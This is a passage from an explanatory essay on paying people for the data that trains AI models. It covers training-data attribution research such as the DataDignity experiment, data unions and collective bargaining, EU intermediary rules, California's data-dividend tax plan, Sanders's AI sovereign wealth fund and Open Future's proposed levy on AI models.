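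Microsoft has also begun research on the technical problem. Voice of Nigeria's *Microsoft Embarks On Research To Trace AI Training Data* describes a job listing for a research intern on a project that aims to show that developers can train models so that the influence of particular photographs or books can be estimated efficiently. According to *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data* (2025), the company calls this "training-time provenance", and Lanier is reportedly involved.

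### The DataDignity experiment

In May 2026, Lanier and two Microsoft colleagues published *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a test of tracing a model's answer to the document in a collection that best supports it. Such tracing is a form of training data attribution, the attempt to estimate which training documents or people contributed to an output.

Such an estimate is usually hard to check because nobody knows where a model learned a given fact. The researchers therefore used AI models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that do not exist. They trained nine small and medium-sized language models on these articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked the models questions whose answers appeared only in those texts.

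They also deliberately made the search difficult. For each article, they wrote a decoy with the same subject and much of the same wording, but with the necessary facts removed or changed. For a question about who built an imaginary bridge, the decoy might describe the bridge without naming the builder. They asked each question in five ways: plainly, with many words replaced, as part of a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly.

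Li and colleagues' best method is a separate model that learns from examples to match answers with their sources. They measured it by Recall@10, the percentage of answers with at least one correct document among the ten highest-ranked. It averaged 52.2%, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven existing search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. The abstract on Microsoft's website gives the figure for existing methods as 35.0%, based on seven methods.

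The new method therefore included a correct document in its list of ten candidates for about half the answers. The rate was 77.2 percent when the researchers asked plainly, but only 17.7 percent when they asked indirectly. This is a clear improvement, and the list can help a person who intends to read the documents. It would be a poor basis for automatic payments, because many of the ten may be wrong, and in almost half the cases none is correct.

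The invented articles also make the task easier because each fact has a single source. On the real internet, thousands of pages may contain the same fact, and the model could have learned it from any of them.

### From a source to a payment

Suppose a model translates a Spanish idiom correctly, and one of Marta's corrections contains that translation. Her correction supports the output. But if a thousand other people supplied the same translation, the model would probably have produced it without her, so her correction may have had almost no causal influence. Developers would have to retrain the model without her correction to find out.

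Li and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They warn that a high rank does not prove causation, and they offer their method as an aid to human reviewers rather than an automatic way to assign legal responsibility. Even with a perfect causal test, whoever set Marta's pay would still have to decide how to share credit among people who supplied the same thing, how much money the translation earned, and how much of that money should go to data rather than to computers and engineers.

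Calculating exact Shapley values is impractical for so many people because it requires the value of every possible combination of contributors, and 30 contributors have more than a billion combinations. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) considers the approach practical only for sharing revenue among a few major data providers. *Content ARCs* (2025) concludes that billions of items are too many for either Shapley values or invisible watermarks, which mark training images so that traces appear in the output.

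Commercial AI services do not disclose their training data, which makes contributions even harder for outsiders to measure. Partly for this reason, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution as "still largely unsolved".

Research on music directly tests Lanier's idea of starting with the most distinctive contributors. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes paying musicians according to their estimated influence on AI-generated music. It simplifies the task by measuring the influence of each musician's whole catalog rather than each song. Musicians with very recognizable styles would benefit from royalties, but current methods are too noisy to track their contribution. Lanier's plan therefore depends on better measurement even for the people who should be easiest to identify.

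Payment is easier to manage when an AI system looks up documents while answering, because the operator can record which ones it used. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme that would pay publishers and independent creators when AI agents use their work, in proportion to estimated Shapley values. The scheme would pay a newspaper whose article an agent had just used, but it would not pay Marta for corrections that a model was trained on years earlier.

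Better measurement may also have less effect than its supporters hope. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* supports Lanier and Weyl's argument about quality, since in its model low pay drives the best annotators out of the market and makes the data worse. But *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a model in which payment can harm creators by leading AI to replace more of their work. In that model, paying better creators a larger share changes how creators divide the money but does not change this outcome.

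Weyl now favors a method that avoids pricing each person's data. *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, which he wrote with Castro Fernandez, responds to the objection that calculating the value of each piece of data would cost most of what the data are worth. According to RadicalxChange, two kinds of information that AI companies already have could replace those calculations. The proportions in which companies mix different kinds of data could determine each group's share, and their measurements of how performance improves as they add data could help determine the total.

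In the simplest version, if data earned $100 million and bilingual text made up 2 percent of the mix, bilingual contributors would receive $2 million. Marta's MID, with its 200,000 members, would get at most $10 a member, and only if it represented every bilingual contributor. This method takes much less work than tracing every output, but a group's share of the mix may differ from its real contribution because the mix also reflects which data were easy to obtain. The MID would still have to decide whether Marta's careful corrections deserved more than $10.

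## How later advocates used and changed the idea

Few later plans include both the bargaining and the payments that Lanier and Weyl proposed. Some advocates want a body that bargains over data but care less about paying its members. Others want to pay people with money from a tax, a levy or public ownership, without any bargaining. The scholars who favor bargaining usually cite Lanier and Weyl or their co-authors. Politicians who promise payments use some of the same language, but that alone does not show they took the idea from the essay.

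### Data unions without wages

In *Data Unions*, a student article in the California Law Review, Freedman (2023) cites Posner and Weyl's union as one designed to get people paid, and proposes one that would control how companies use data instead. Freedman worries that payment would encourage people to hand over even more data. Members would elect the union's leaders, their data would go first to the union, and companies would have to negotiate with it for access. The union could refuse to supply data to immigration agencies, for example, or require a company to reveal how its algorithm works. It could charge fees to cover its costs, but Freedman thinks paying each member would probably be too complex.

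Freedman builds on Viljoen's argument that sharing one person's data can harm people who had no part in the agreement, and tries to solve the problem by organizing unions by where people live. Suppose two neighbors with similar lives join different unions, and only one union guards its members' location data. A company can still learn a lot about that union's member from the other neighbor's movements. If both belonged to the same local union, a single policy would cover them, and both could vote on it. Freedman suggests a national union with regional, state and local branches, so that a small town could share New York City's bargaining power.

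This structure would also stop rival unions from undercutting each other, a serious weakness of competing MIDs. But members could not leave for a better union, and Freedman acknowledges that some would have to live with policies they oppose. A union that stored a whole country's data would also be an attractive target for hackers and for the government. Freedman leaves open whether Congress would have to create the unions or citizens could build them as apps. An app could not force companies to negotiate, so the plan probably needs a law.

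Weyl has also kept the bargaining body, but in a looser form. In *Prosocial Media* (2025), Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues cite the 2018 essay for MIDs and suggest that existing communities could also act as intermediaries for their members' data, both on social media and when companies train AI models on members' posts. On the platform they propose, people and communities pay subscriptions to give more weight to content they value. Advertisers can target these users only with their consent, and must compensate them with money or with extra weight for the content they prefer. This position is milder than the 2018 essay's attack on targeted advertising, since the advertising would continue on terms that users accept.

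They also write that data intermediaries are forming with government support in India and Taiwan. This is evidence that governments take the idea seriously, but not that any of these bodies has won payments for ordinary users.

### Bargaining with AI companies

The later paper that most clearly builds on the essay is *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025), which Matt Prewitt wrote with two computer scientists. They cite the essay when they describe the bodies that would bargain, and say they draw on research about data dignity and data as labor. They focus mainly on journalists, researchers and creative professionals rather than Facebook users, but also want consumers and communities to organize.

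Their economic argument differs from Lanier and Weyl's. Information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, secrecy, public funding and monopolies. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect AI to weaken copyright in particular, because a model can extract the useful content of a text without copying the parts the law protects. People would then have less reason to produce information, or more reason to keep it secret.

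Lanier and Weyl blame low pay for data on monopsony, so more companies competing for it should raise the price. But if pay is low because anyone can copy the data, more buyers will not help much, and the people who produce it have to control access together.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li also doubt that making all information public would spread power, because the companies with the most money could do the most with it. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", wealth and control over information end up with very few actors or even one. They would rather have trusted representatives hold information and release it on agreed terms, which could include limits on how a company uses it and reports from that company, as well as payment.

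They ask different groups for different things:

- Regulators should state that joint bargaining over information does not violate antitrust law, or create a "safe harbor" that protects it.
- Producers of information should pool their rights and stop AI companies from getting the same material by other routes.
- Researchers should improve estimates of how data affect a model, so that both sides can judge an offer, and design better tools for controlling the use of data.
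- Large technology companies should support bargaining, because it would bring them better data and keep their customers from becoming poorer.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li treat the legal change as perhaps the most important, since people may not organize at all if they fear an antitrust case. There is some tension in their argument. They consider ordinary regulation of AI inadequate partly because AI companies have so much political influence, but the same companies could lobby against an antitrust safe harbor. A safe harbor is at least a smaller request than asking governments to manage the industry. They also concede that organized producers could become a cartel, which would harm the market in its own way.

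### European rules for intermediaries

The European Union's Data Governance Act regulates companies and organizations that help people and businesses share data. It requires these "data intermediation services" to notify the authorities, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The category is broader than MIDs, and the resemblance does not show that EU lawmakers drew on Lanier and Weyl.

Few intermediaries have appeared. In *Data Intermediation Services*, the software company SealMetrics reports 27 registered providers, compared with the 100 to 150 that officials expected. It blames the burden of registration, though weak demand could be another reason. The figure does not show how many of the 27 bargain for ordinary people.

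The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would make registration voluntary, but only registered providers could use an official EU label. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* warns that this would weaken the link between registration and enforceable safeguards, so the label might mean little. The change would make it easier to start a MID, but members could find it harder to tell whether theirs was independent of the companies that buy data.

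The proposal is not yet law. A June 2026 summary by MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that the European Parliament's draft includes new rules on data intermediation. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 and will then still have to negotiate with the member states.

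Another part of the package could matter more for bargaining. Cornelißen explains that the member states want to let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this argument, but its legality is disputed. A MID would struggle to sell companies permission they did not need, unless its members had an effective right to object.

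### California's data dividend

California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a "data dividend" in his 2019 State of the State speech. He wanted Californians to share in the wealth that companies create from their data, but he did not specify how to value the data or divide the money. The California Data Dividends Working Group (2020), an independent team of scholars and practitioners, formed in response and wrote a detailed plan.

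It is unclear whether Newsom drew on Lanier and Weyl. The working group knew their research, since it cites *Radical Markets* and the data-as-labor paper when discussing how to value individual contributions. It also describes producing data as "collective labor", but concludes that individuals should not try to sell the result. It compares one person's data to a single seam on a shirt in a clothing factory, which is real work but has no market apart from the finished shirt.

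The group therefore recommends that California tax a company's revenue according to how many Californians' data it stores. A car dealer that keeps records to schedule its customers would probably pay nothing, while a large social network would pay heavily. The count would include people whom a company can recognize through cookies or device identifiers, even if they never opened an account. Because the tax depends on users and revenue in California, a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. The group prefers to tax revenue rather than profits because many of these companies give up profits to grow. A separate tax on sales of personal data would discourage companies from selling their records to reduce their user count.

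The plan recommends no specific rates and is inconsistent about how they should vary. In the main text, companies with more users should pay a higher rate, but in an appendix the rate falls with each new bracket. Under the appendix's version, the largest companies could pay a lower average rate than medium-sized ones.

The working group decided against sending the money to residents. It assumed that a modest tax might raise $1.31 billion a year, a tenth of the state's corporate tax revenue. Divided among about 40 million people, that would be roughly $33 each. Paying each resident $1,000 would require $40 billion, about three times the state's corporate tax revenue. The group also feared that legislators would cut schools and other services in a recession to preserve a popular payment, as it believes has happened in Alaska, which pays residents from its oil fund.

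It was even more opposed to paying people according to the value of their data. It argued that the methods were unreliable and would probably create new inequalities, and that poorer people might give up more privacy to earn more.

Instead, the group would spend the money on public goods such as education, public wifi and savings accounts that the state opens for children at birth. The small sum is a problem here too. The group cites an estimate that closing the racial wealth gap would take accounts of $50,000 to $60,000 for children in the poorest quarter of families. At that price, $1.31 billion a year would pay for accounts for about 22,000 to 26,000 of the roughly 400,000 children born in the state each year.

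A new Data Relations Board would study the data economy, decide which companies owed the tax, and recommend changes as technology developed. The group compares it to the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates air pollution and funds research on it. The board would also run public data trusts, which would collect useful government data and offer companies tax breaks for adding their own.

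The plan leaves some room for bargaining. Users who joined a data cooperative would count less toward a company's tax, or not at all, so the company could either pay the state or negotiate with its users. The cooperatives could not sell data permanently, a rule Lanier and Weyl also wanted for MIDs. Cooperatives could also take one another to a special forum if a deal wrongfully harmed people outside it. The forum partly addresses Viljoen's example of Ben, whom the authorities detained because of Adam's tattoo images, but Ben would still need a cooperative willing to bring his case.

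The group's example of a working cooperative is MIDATA in Switzerland. Its members contribute medical data and choose a level of privacy, and MIDATA negotiates with commercial users on their behalf. It shows that an organization can represent people in decisions about their data. But as a nonprofit, it pays its members no cash, so it offers no evidence about the incomes that Lanier and Weyl promised.

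Andrew Yang, a former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, kept the idea of paying individuals for their data. In June 2020 he launched the Data Dividend Project, which asked people to sign up so that it could use their rights under California's privacy law to seek payment from technology companies. Yang presented data as people's property, so his project is open to the objections that Sprigman and Clarke raise against data ownership.

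### Public ownership of AI companies

By 2026, politicians were talking less about data companies and more about AI companies. On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies, as his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. According to Fortune (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales.

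McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that a seven-person commission would manage the fund's shares. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could also block company decisions that would hurt the public. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for each American.

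The payment depends on how much cash the companies can distribute. If they paid a 5% dividend to their private shareholders as well, they would need about $700 billion a year, more than the combined revenue of Alphabet and Meta in 2024. The public would also bear losses if the companies' value fell, although McNeal writes that only the companies would. The public would own half of their stock, so the fund would shrink and later payments would probably fall.

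In a statement that McNeal quotes, Sanders justifies the bill by saying that AI is based on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and the work of millions of creative people. Lanier similarly calls AI a collaboration among the people who supplied the data, but Sanders does not mention him or Weyl in his statement on the bill. Lanier wants to identify the people who mattered most to an output, while Sanders would pay everyone the same amount, so Marta would receive $1,000 whether or not she had ever corrected a translation.

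James Talarico, a Democrat from Texas, made an "AI dividend" central to his 2026 Senate campaign. Knight (2026) reports in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* that Talarico told a crowd in Arlington that AI companies use "our collective intellectual property" and that "we want our royalty checks". He also said that every American citizen would own a piece of the companies. Knight gives no amount or method of payment.

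By using the word "royalty," Talarico comes closer to Lanier and Weyl's language than Sanders does, but his plan seems closer to Sanders's bill. Royalties would require a record of whose work the companies used, but an owner gets a share of the profits without one. *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race, AP Calls* (Elliott, 2026) reported his victory on November 4. He takes office in January 2027 and could then introduce a bill.

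### A levy on AI models

A European proposal would pay creators without requiring each of them to negotiate. The digital policy organization Open Future published it on November 10, 2026, in *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a discussion paper for a European Commission consultation on copyright. Open Future says the proposal builds on the organization's earlier work and follows a call by the French AI company Mistral for a levy on behalf of content creators. The paper does not present the plan as a version of data dignity.

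Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of that revenue into a fund if they had trained the models on publicly available content. The rule would apply wherever a company was based and wherever it trained its models. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay.

Most of the money would go to creators and other copyright holders through collective management organizations, like those that already collect royalties for musicians. Authors and performers would have a guaranteed share that they could not sign away. A fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

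Open Future argues that individual licenses cannot do this because the largest AI companies make deals with the largest copyright holders and leave out everyone else. Google's payments to Reddit fit that pattern, since Reddit, not the people who wrote the posts, negotiated the price. A levy could fund payments to more of those people, though it is unclear how a collecting organization would find Marta or decide how much to pay her for her corrections. The organization would probably not pay her for platforms' records of her browsing, because the plan concerns creative works.

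In return for the levy, copyright holders would lose the right to opt out of AI training on publicly available content. They could still keep a work out of training by putting it behind a paywall or another access control. A newspaper with subscribers can refuse this way, but the option is much less useful to an illustrator who needs strangers to see her work, or to someone who joins a public discussion.

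Open Future consulted Mistral and another AI developer, Black Forest Labs, while preparing the proposal, but says the result is its own. The paper leaves some questions open, including the size of the shares, and contains no draft law.

### How the plans compare

The plans that rely on taxes or public ownership don't need to trace each person's contribution, which current methods do poorly. But these plans give people less control over how companies use their data.

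| Plan | Who pays | Who receives | Does it measure contributions? | Can people refuse a use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and Weyl's MIDs | Companies that use data | Members of each MID | Unsettled | Yes, through the MID |
| Freedman's data unions | Companies that want access | The union, to cover its costs | No | Yes, by voting on union policy |
| Weyl and colleagues' social media design | Subscribers and advertisers | Platforms, creators, and users or communities that accept advertising | Partly, by ranking content | They can refuse targeted advertising |
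| Vincent, Prewitt and Li's collective bargaining | AI companies | Producers of information | Yes, as a guide for bargaining | Yes, through representatives |
| California Data Dividends Working Group's tax | Companies that store or sell many people's data | The public, through services and savings accounts | No, it counts users | Only through a cooperative |
| Sanders's public fund | The largest AI companies, in stock | Every American | No | Not individually, but a commission could block company decisions |
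| Talarico's AI dividend | AI companies | American citizens | Not specified | Not specified |
| Open Future's levy | Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU | Creators, other copyright holders and public institutions | Not to set the levy; division among creators is unsettled | Only by restricting access to the work |
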